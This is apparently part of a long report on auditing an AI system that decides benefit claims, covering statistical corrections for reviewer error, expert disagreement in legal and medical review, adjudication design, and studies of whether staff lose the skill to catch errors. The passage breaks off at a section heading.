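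Edwards and colleagues illustrate the formula with a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from an earlier study that tried the test on just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and −1.0% if one more of the 32 had tested positive.

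The agency would do a little better. With 1,000 reviews, its corrected estimate of 1% would have a margin of about ±1.3 points if it knew the reviewers' error rate exactly, and about ±2 points if it had measured that rate on 500 other claims. These margins are rough because they use the normal approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because of this approximation.

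The correction makes the most difference when errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to an AI judge that decided whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. The judge recognised 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. At those rates, the formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged, because there the false matches and missed matches cancel out.

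Reviewers may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other, which a single error rate would hide. Suppose they wrongly refuse 1% of valid claims but wrongly approve 10% of invalid ones. If a tenth of the machine's refusals are wrong, reviewers will dispute about 19% of its refusals, nearly twice the true error rate. The agency should correct approvals and refusals separately, with a different *α* and *β* for each.

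Reviewers may also make more mistakes on the claims that the machine gets wrong, since a badly scanned file is hard for both. If they err on 3% of all claims but on 30% of those the machine gets wrong, the disagreement rate falls to 3.4%. An agency that assumed that reviewers' mistakes were independent of the machine's would then estimate the machine's error rate at 0.4%, less than half the true figure.

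The formula cannot be used if *α* + *β* equals 1, because disagreement is then just as likely whether the machine is right or wrong. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case in their own company's ordering agent for food and drink. An automated check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use an AI judge's quality scores. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, but the check passed all 100, so no correction could recover the error rate from its results.

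### Finding the reviewers' error rate

One way to measure reviewers is to have two of them decide the same claims without seeing each other's answers. If their mistakes are independent, the disagreement rate *D* between two people with error rates *a* and *b* satisfies

1 − 2*D* = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*).

Two equally accurate reviewers who disagree on 5.8% of claims must therefore each be wrong on about 3%.

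The same equation holds between a reviewer and the machine. With two reviewers and the machine, the agency has three disagreement rates and three unknown error rates, so it no longer has to assume that the reviewers are equally good. If each reviewer disagrees with the machine on 3.94% of claims and with the other reviewer on 5.82%, the machine's error rate satisfies

1 − 2*e* = √(0.9212 × 0.9212 ÷ 0.8836) = 0.98,

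which gives 1% without anyone knowing the right answer to a single claim.

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, extends this idea to many reviewers and estimates each reviewer's rate for each kind of mistake. A computer first takes the majority answer to each claim as correct and scores every reviewer against those answers. It then recalculates the most likely answers, giving more weight to reviewers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The model can therefore overrule a majority. If approval and refusal are equally likely beforehand, and one reviewer who errs 2% of the time disagrees with two who each err 20% of the time, the lone reviewer has a 75% chance of being right.

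These methods need reviewers who are right more often than not and whose mistakes are independent. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, state the independence assumption for the wider family of models that includes Dawid-Skene. The assumption is easy to violate. Suppose every reviewer misreads a rule that affects 1% of claims, on top of their 3% of individual slips. Two reviewers will still disagree on 5.8% of claims, so the agency will still put their error rate at 3%. It will attribute the errors from the shared misreading to the machine and report a machine error rate of 2% instead of 1%. If the machine was trained on the reviewers' past decisions, it may share the misreading, and then there will be no sign of it in the data.

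Many organisations report an agreement statistic instead of an error rate. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two reviewers who each approve 90% of claims would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 94.2%, kappa is 0.68. If the same reviewers, with the same error rate, moved to a queue where half the claims deserved refusal, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.88. A change in kappa from one month to the next may therefore reflect a different mix of claims rather than better or worse reviewing.

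Even perfect agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, showed 25 drawings of the letter T to 11 people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, and asked them to judge without a ruler which were taller than they were wide. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, and two people who gave identical answers to all 25 were right on only 68%.

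An expert panel gives a better reference if its members decide separately before they talk. If three people each err independently on 3% of claims, their majority is wrong on only about 0.3%, but voting doesn't correct a misunderstanding they all share. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers checked 400 random cases from a dataset about decisions made under fixed rules. They made their own judgements before seeing the dataset's labels or each other's answers, and they recorded cases that stayed ambiguous separately from those with too little evidence. After they settled their differences, the dataset's final decisions matched theirs in 385 of the 400 cases.

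Later events can sometimes show whether a claim was valid without another opinion. For example, an employer's corrected payroll may show months later that a claimant was off work for three weeks. This method assumes that the truth is discovered equally often whatever the decision was, which is as unlikely here as it is with appeals. New evidence can also make a decision look wrong even though it was right based on the file at the time. Planted cases with known answers avoid the wait but have other problems.

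### How often experts disagree

An error rate of 3% would be optimistic for some kinds of review. Barnett and Godjevac (2011), in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, analysed a trial in which seven teams of attorneys coded the same 12,130 sets of documents, most of them emails with attachments. All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the sets. Pairs of teams agreed on 75% on average, with a range of 66% to 85%. The company that ran the trial wanted to choose a supplier but gave up because it didn't trust either of the two law firms involved to provide the right answers.

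In the trial, two pairs of teams each agreed on about 75% of the documents, but one pair had a kappa of 0.52 and the other 0.37. The second pair's kappa was lower because both teams rejected most documents, so they would have agreed more often by chance.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a similar result from a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot. Two professional teams reviewed 5,000 documents and disagreed on 1,487, or 30%. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28%.

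Experts don't always agree with themselves either. Roger Christman, a senior archivist in Virginia, classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. At least two years later, he reviewed 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier answers. Cormack and Grossman estimate that, of the emails he would have placed under a legal hold in at least one review, he would have chosen 81% both times. For two other classifications, the figures were 60% and 64%. These percentages leave out the emails he rejected both times. When those are included, his two reviews agreed about the legal hold on roughly 99% of all the emails, because most plainly had nothing to do with it.

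Medical coders, who translate doctors' notes into standard codes for billing, are also inconsistent. Barnett and Godjevac cite a 2006 study of 720 radiology notes in which coders agreed with each other 47% of the time and with their own earlier work 64% of the time. Those figures aren't comparable with the lawyers' 75%, because coders choose from thousands of codes and the lawyers had only two options.

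### Mistakes and unclear rules

If two equally accurate teams agree on 75% of documents and their mistakes are independent, each must be wrong on about 15%. This assumes that every document has a right answer, which Barnett and Godjevac doubt. They argue that relevance is a matter of degree and that each team draws the line in a different place. Their data give this some support, because one team marked 23% of the document sets relevant and another marked 54%, and random mistakes are unlikely to produce a gap that large.

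Grossman and Cormack reach the opposite conclusion using data from TREC 2009, a research exercise in which teams searched Enron emails for a mock lawsuit. Law students and contract lawyers coded 49,285 documents. The teams appealed 2,976 of those decisions, and senior lawyers overturned 2,652. When Grossman and Cormack examined samples of the overturned decisions, they found the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% and clearly wrong in about 5%, and considered only about 5% arguable. They had expected most to be borderline.

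This is good evidence that people make many plain mistakes, but it probably understates ambiguity, because the sample contained only decisions that a team had appealed and a senior lawyer had reversed. Grossman and Cormack had also both taken part in TREC 2009, Grossman as one of the senior lawyers. She later looked again at ten of her rulings that Cormack had disputed or found arguable, without seeing how anyone had coded them. She confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable. In a third blind review of the 901 emails on which his first two answers differed, Christman sided sometimes with one answer and sometimes with the other, and he called the work challenging.

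The agency needs to separate reviewers' mistakes from ambiguous rules because training can reduce mistakes, but only a clearer rule can remove an ambiguity. Suppose the rules require a certificate "for each week of absence" and a claimant sends one certificate saying she is unfit "until further notice". Two careful reviewers could decide differently. The agency should let senior reviewers record that the rules support either decision, and ask them which rule is unclear. If a sample of 1,000 decisions produces 40 disagreements, and the senior reviewers attribute ten to the machine, 26 to the reviewer and four to unclear rules, the agency can report that the machine's error rate is between 1.0% and 1.4%. It can then clarify the rules they named and see whether the disagreements stop.

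### Adjudication and shared mistakes

Adjudicating every disagreement is much less fragile than the Rogan-Gladen correction, because the adjudicator's mistakes affect only a few claims. In the example at the start of this section, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 40 disagreements, and ten of those would be machine errors. An adjudicator who got 5% of the 40 wrong would report about 11 machine errors instead of ten.

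This method's weakness is that nobody rechecks claims on which the reviewer and the machine made the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the audit misses only 3% of the machine's errors. But if the bad scans and confusing forms that mislead the machine also cause reviewers to miss 30% of its errors, the audit misses 30% too, however careful the adjudicator is. The litigation studies have the same gap. In the adjudicated answers from the study by Roitblat and colleagues, everything the two teams agreed on counts as correct, and TREC 2009 did the same with every decision that nobody appealed.

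The agency can close the gap by also adjudicating a random share of the agreements, as Abou Mrad and colleagues advise. Suppose the adjudicator re-decides 96 of the 960 agreements, so each one represents ten. If both reviewer and machine were wrong on one of the 96, the agency adds ten errors to the ten it found among the disagreements, and its estimate rises from 1% to 2%.

Since a single claim can have that much influence, a second adjudicator should confirm any error found among the agreements. Without that check, an adjudicator who is wrong on 1% of claims would report about one false error in every 96 claims.

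Finding no errors in the 96 would be only mildly reassuring. Even if there were 28 shared mistakes among the 960 agreements, the adjudicator would have a 5% chance of seeing none. If the agency checks 96 agreements every month for a year and finds no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of shared mistakes among agreements. The agency can also check a larger share of the claims where shared mistakes seem most likely, such as those with poor scans, and weight the results accordingly.

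The adjudicator shouldn't know which answer was the machine's, because they may favour it if they trust the system, or reject it if they dislike the system or want to support a colleague. Mixing in claims on which the reviewer and the system agreed also helps, because an adjudicator who sees only disputed claims knows that somebody has made a mistake. Cormack and Grossman report criticism that the senior lawyers at TREC 2009 did not review the appeals blind, and that this biased the results in favour of the participating teams.

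An adjudicator who can't see the earlier answers may repeat an error that a reviewer's note could have prevented, such as missing a second certificate that is upside down on page six. Cormack and Grossman leave open whether it is better for a person reconsidering a case to be blind or informed. The agency could do both by having the adjudicator first record a decision from the file alone, then read the reasons for each side, labelled A and B in random order, and make a final decision. If the reasons contain only page numbers and rules, the writing style won't reveal which side is the machine's.

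### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewers

If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, one reviewer's unchecked answers are a poor standard for judging a machine that is wrong 1% of the time. Even a perfect machine would appear to get 3% of claims wrong, and it could improve its score only by copying the reviewer's mistakes. Cormack and Grossman describe the same problem in tests of very accurate search tools.

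Machines, or people working with them, sometimes outperform human reviewers. At TREC 2009, two teams that combined software with human review found on average 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents they selected were relevant. Grossman and Cormack estimated that the human reviewers who did the first coding found 59% of the relevant documents, and that 32% of the documents they selected were relevant. Cormack worked on one of the two teams, and critics objected that the human reviewers were poorly trained. Whether mach​ines are generally better than people at document review is still disputed. Keeling and colleagues argued in 2020 that attorneys remain better, and Grossman and Cormack replied in 2021 that the paper contained a material error.

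A weaker reviewer can still audit a stronger machine if the two make different mistakes. The agency's reviewers are three times as likely to be wrong as its system, but they disagree with it on 97 of the 100 errors it makes in 10,000 claims. A disagreement only marks a claim for closer study, and a careful adjudicator will side with the machine on the other 297 disagreements, where the reviewer is wrong. Cormack and Grossman simulated a similar division of work on an old test collection, sending disagreements between a search tool and one person to a second person. This found 64% of the relevant documents, and 82% of the documents selected were relevant. The corresponding figures for one person reading the entire collection would have been 57% and 69%.

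The objection is harder to answer when the adjudicator is also worse than the machine at judging the disputed claims. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers will wrongly dispute about 30 correct decisions. If the adjudicator sides with the reviewer on a third of those, the agency will report about twice as many machine errors as there are. For questions of fact, the agency should then look for better evidence instead of more opinions. It could ask the employer for the dates of absence, for example, as the U.S. Department of Labor's investigators do. The agency and ultimately the courts have the authority to decide what a benefit rule means, so a machine that applies some other reading is wrong, even if it does so more consistently than any reviewer.

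## Whether reviewers lose the skill to catch errors

Blind review works only while reviewers can decide a case well without the AI system. Suppose the agency's system makes 28 errors in a sample of 1,000 claims, the reviewers catch 97% of them, and a careful adjudicator settles every disagreement. The agency counts about 27 errors. If the reviewers' skill declined and their catch rate fell by a fifth, the agency would count about 22, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the system.

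People who worry about this usually call it deskilling, a word that covers at least four different problems.

### Four problems with one name

A benefits officer who decided sick-pay claims for ten years could lose the ability after a few years of leaving them to the system. A recruit who joins after the system arrives may never acquire it. An officer who monitors the system's decisions may be able to spot a wrong one but stop looking hard, because nearly all of them are right. And an officer who does look hard may still go along with the system's wrong answer. In all four cases the officer lets a wrong decision through, so the agency can't tell from a count of missed errors which problem it has.

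| Problem | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Losing an acquired skill | Without the system, an officer decides comparable claims less accurately than the same officer did before it arrived |
| Never acquiring the skill | Without the system, recruits who trained with it decide claims less accurately than recruits who trained without it |
| Paying less attention while monitoring | An officer passes a wrong decision without opening the documents, but gets similar claims right when deciding them from scratch |
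| Deferring to a displayed answer | An officer reads the documents and still adopts the system's wrong decision, but gets similar claims right when the screen hides it |

The experiments on displayed answers described earlier, in mammography and elsewhere, mainly measure deference. They provide little evidence of whether reviewers have lost skill, because a radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion today might read the same image correctly tomorrow without the suggestion.

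Poor unaided work can mean that people lost a skill or that they never acquired it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way to test what people can do on their own after using AI to check facts, and explains which comparison is needed to show each problem. If people who practised with AI do worse on a later test than people who practised without it, they learned less, but both groups may have improved. Showing that anyone got worse requires comparable scores from an earlier date.

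Trattner also asks that the test use new cases, because people may remember the old ones, and that it take place some time after practice, because an immediate effect may not last. Few studies of AI use meet all of these conditions.

### Skills that people stop using

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice. They also lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed. Deciding claims is a mental task that demands accuracy, so one would expect officers to lose the skill without practice. But the meta-analysis covers people who had stopped doing a task, and an officer who reads claims to check the AI system's decisions still does part of the old job.

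Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they supervise an autopilot for much of a flight and must still be able to take over. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested which flying skills such pilots had kept. According to Trattner's summary, skills the pilots rarely practised had got worse, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures. Their hand control of the aircraft held up better. They also had trouble recognising when an instrument had failed, a task similar to a reviewer's when a machine is wrong. The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, though, so some of the weaknesses may have been there all along.

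Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) describe an accounting firm that discovered how far its staff's skill had eroded only when it dropped the software that had been doing the work. We can't tell from one firm how common this is, and because staff come and go, some of the accountants may never have learned the work. The timing matters to an auditor because the firm already needed the skill when it found out. A small monthly sample of work done without the software might have given some warning.

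### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on AI and lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of doctors' skill at this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Some clinics now use AI tools that mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

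Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who had grown used to an AI tool did worse without it. Four Polish clinics had introduced one in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off at random from day to day. The team compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those that the same 19 doctors did with the tool off in the three months afterwards. It left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

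| | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, on days without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Share in which the doctor found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. This would be a large loss of ability if the drop reflects a real change in skill.

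The trial randomised which days the tool was on, but not the date it was introduced, so other changes that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting days with and without AI.

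Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this jump in workload could have caused the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If the clinics had been busy with screening before January, their total workload may not have risen much.

A change in the patients seems the more serious possibility. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors in the study found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, and adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, though, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

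*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections, some from a comment in the same journal. One is that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. Shorter withdrawals would have pointed to haste instead of lost ability. Another is that the other measures didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss, according to the paper. But adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by a fifth, which only just missed statistical significance, and advanced adenomas were so rare that a fall of a third could easily have gone undetected.

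A stronger doubt comes from the days with the tool switched on, when the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That is higher than the 22.4% on days without it, but lower than the 28.4% before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such tools raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average, so with the same patients one would expect a rate well above 30%. Chance could explain the gap between 28.4% and 25.3%. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall on days without the tool too. Or the doctors may have got worse at something the tool doesn't do for them, such as bringing every fold of the bowel into view.

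Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from these figures. Trials of AI tools usually compare doctors using the tool with similar doctors working without it. If using the tool makes doctors worse when they work without it, the comparison overstates the tool's benefit. An agency could make the same mistake if it judged its system by comparing its staff's work with and without the system.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. Clinics with high rates at the start fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to drift back to normal, which could explain why those clinics fell more than others. It explains the fall across all four clinics less well, because nobody chose them for their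 high starting rates.

### Whether the Polish doctors lost a skill

Even if the fall was real and wasn't due to the patients, it doesn't look much like skill decay. The doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, so they never stopped practising, and three months is a short time to forget a skill they had used for decades.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who lean on a tool become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Two letters to the journal offer related explanations. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other parts of the examination. They don't consider this shift harmful as long as hospitals maintain the skills doctors need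 when the tool is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors looked over less of the picture when they had AI, and infer that the doctors had begun to wait for the AI's marks instead of searching themselves.

These changes of habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. To test which has occurred, one could ask doctors to search as carefully as they can on a day without AI. If their detection rate immediately returned to its old level, they had kept the skill but stopped using it fully. The Polish study covered only ordinary work, so its results can't distinguish a change of habit from a lost skill.

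The distinction matters more for designing a remedy than it does for patients. More practice should help with skill decay, but these doctors already had far more unaided practice than the agency's reviewers would get from 50 blind claims a month. If the fall in the Polish doctors' performance was real, it happened even though they worked unaided on nearly half their cases.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials to test whether the effect is real. The study can't support a much stronger conclusion.

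### Later colonoscopy studies

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on this question only in the Polish study. Studies from Norway and Japan looked for the same loss of skill in colonoscopy and did not find it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Six were experienced and seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without an AI tool, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. They could establish this faster than whether the doctor had found an adenoma, which requires a laboratory test.

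| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. After the tool was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, and after adjustment for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors had returned almost exactly to theirs. Among the experienced doctors, three did better at the end than at the beginning and three did worse.

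This study followed the same people over time and took the tool away completely, so it is a better test of lasting loss than the Polish study. But it isn't precise enough to rule out a loss. The interval for the experienced doctors' final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, and the lower end would be a fall almost as large as the one in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year study, and their ordinary progress could have hidden some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

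Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so any bad habits the Norwegians had formed may have had time to wear off. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have largely ignored the tool and so had no reason to come to depend on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, evidently thinks neither settles the question.

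In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese centre that put an AI tool in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. The study involved 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without the tool, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same.

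An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That seems too strong. The doctors worked in both kinds of room throughout, so no group went without the tool, and three years of experience could have offset a small loss of skill. The editorial notes that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners and included developers of the tool among its authors. It also describes the loss of skill in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included none.

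The detection rate can stay steady while what doctors find changes. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors in the Japanese study found more cancers without the tool than with it, and wonder whether AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other, and that most were so large that a doctor would hardly need a tool to see them. He also thinks the patients in the two groups probably differed. The reply gives the rates as 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%, so the gap may be smaller than reported.

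Whoever is right about the cancers, average accuracy can hide the loss of a particular skill in other work too. The agency's reviewers could get worse at recognising forged certificates but better at spotting missing signatures, and their average over all claims would show no loss.

### Learning a task with AI help

The evidence on never acquiring a skill includes randomised experiments, which make it easier to blame the AI. Most of them are very short.

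In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Trattner reports that access to AI reduced their measured mastery of the library, and that how they used it seemed to matter. Both their understanding and their ability to find faults in code suffered, and the second effect makes this one of the few results that bear on catching errors. The sample was small, and the programmers were new to the library, so the experiment could not show whether AI use erodes existing skill with it.

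*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments with paid online participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants who had been given the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

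Much of that gap may come from whom the team excluded. It dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and almost anyone could solve three with AI. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so the group with AI probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. In a second experiment with 667 people, Liu and colleagues measured ability beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

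Six points is still a noticeable drop after a session of about 15 minutes. But the test came minutes after the AI was taken away, and participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong. People who had just lost an easy way to get answers may not have felt like working out fractions by hand. If so, the drop reflects reduced effort rather than lost skill, and it might be gone the next day.

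People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people who had AI available and didn't use it solved 89%, far more than the 77% solved by people who had no AI to use. Declining help is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably keener or better to begin with. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their higher score doesn't show that hints are harmless or that answers are harmful.

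*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, has the same weakness. Participants who asked for AI help in the middle of the session later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked, but slower solvers may have been more likely to ask.

Studies in schools cover longer periods. Trattner describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better during practice but worse on a later test than students without AI. A version designed to guide students, not simply help them, largely removed the harm. A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. These students were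 not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate is reliable only if late adopters' results are a good indication of how early adopters would have done without it.

The harm isn't universal. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which help from AI left people neither better nor worse afterwards. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues (2025), people did better on their own after explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative than after explanations of the AI's choice alone. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained in colonoscopy with an AI tool later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without one. The study included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for the result.

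People may learn less when the AI does the part they are supposed to be learning, which would explain most of these results. A colonoscopy tool marks a growth, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, bring the growth into view and decide whether it is real. The assistant in the fractions experiments, by contrast, gave the finished answer. A benefits system that approves or refuses claims is much more like the fractions assistant, so a recruit who learns the rules by reading its decisions is probably at greater risk than the colonoscopy results suggest.

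Recruits who never learned to catch errors will eventually be a bigger problem for the agency than any older staff who forget how. If a fifth of its staff leave each year, about two-thirds of the reviewers five years after the system is introduced will have joined since then. Tests that look only for a decline in the same person would miss the problem, because these reviewers never had the skill.

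### Deciding cases and catching a machine's errors

Nearly all of these studies measure how well people do a task themselves rather than whether they notice a machine's errors. This matters less for blind review, because a blind reviewer only has to decide the claim. Studies of unaided work therefore test the ability that the audit relies on, although finding polyps is very different from reading sick notes.

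It is weaker evidence about the officers who check the system's decisions on the other 99,000 claims. They need to know the right answer, but they also have to suspect a wrong one when it looks plausible and most of the decisions around it are right. An officer could still decide claims correctly but get worse at spotting such errors, and a test of unaided decisions would not detect the loss. The nearest evidence comes from the pilots who failed to recognise a broken instrument and the programmers who struggled to find faults in code, but neither group's job was to check an AI system's decisions.

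Trattner summarises a fact-checking study by Rani and colleagues (2026) that comes somewhat closer. In sessions over four weeks, the same people judged whether claims were true, in dialogue with an AI. They were more accurate with its help. Their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve from week to week, so they don't seem to have learned much from it. On new claims they judged straight after using the AI, they got worse as the weeks went on.

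That last result could mean that people were losing the habit of judging for themselves. But the study had no group that did the same work for four weeks without AI, and people may also get worse at a repetitive task because they are bored. If they had lost the ability itself, one would also expect their accuracy at the start of each session to fall, and Trattner mentions no such fall.

An agency can't judge its staff's own skill by watching them work with the system. In the logic puzzle study, people's speed with AI help overestimated their later unaided speed by 0.22 items a minute, while the speed of those who worked without help slightly underestimated their later speed. The agency's assisted decisions could likewise stay excellent for years while its staff's skills declined, because the system would be supplying most of the accuracy.

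None of these studies tested professional reviewers before an AI system took over their work and again a year or two later. The claim that reviewers lose their skill therefore rests mainly on the disuse research, the studies of pilots and one disputed result from Poland. The evidence that recruits learn less is stronger, though it comes mostly from students and online volunteers. An agency that wants to settle the question for its own staff needs to record how accurately they decide claims before it starts using the system, because it can't recover that baseline later.

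## Whether blind review keeps the skill, and how to test it

Blind review is supposed to keep reviewers competent because they have to decide for themselves when they can't see the machine's decision. That practice should preserve their skill at judging claims, and reviewers who keep the skill should notice when the machine judges a claim badly. Each step of this argument is plausible, but there seems to be no published trial in which some reviewers do regular blind or AI-free work, others do none, and researchers later compare how many errors each group catches.

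Many people recommend practising without AI anyway. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by a European medical society, calls for periodic "AI-off" practice, and *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review, encourages doctors to set aside time for "AI-free" work. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unassisted tasks and gradually making the unassisted ones harder. Its participants don't seem to have worked that way, so the study couldn't test the advice.

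### The evidence for each step

Hiding the system's decision makes reviewers decide for themselves, as long as nothing in the packet reveals it and they don't ask a chatbot. But hiding the decision can't make them try hard. The system has already paid or refused the agency's sampled claims, and a senior colleague will settle any disagreement. A reviewer who knows this may read less carefully than an officer whose decision is final.

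The practice reviewers get from an unaided decision probably depends on how much they think about it. In the logic puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people's later skill was more closely associated with how much they had reasoned for themselves while AI was available than with how often they had asked it for help. This is encouraging for blind review, although people who reason more may simply be better at puzzles. It also suggests that people can sometimes get practice with the AI still on. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people kept their AI assistant but got feedback that prompted them to reflect on their own thinking, and they relied on the assistant less for ready-made answers. This may help them keep learning, but getting them to do better afterwards than people who never had AI remains a challenge.

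Most of the evidence that practice preserves skill comes from aviation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. Nobody assigned the pilots to fly more or less, so keener pilots may have both practised more and performed better. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the existing evidence isolates the effect of practice on people's later ability to detect errors unaided.

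The last step, from judging claims well to catching a machine's errors, matters most for the officers who see the system's decision while checking the other 99,000 claims. One old experiment is directly relevant to this step.

### Ten minutes of manual control

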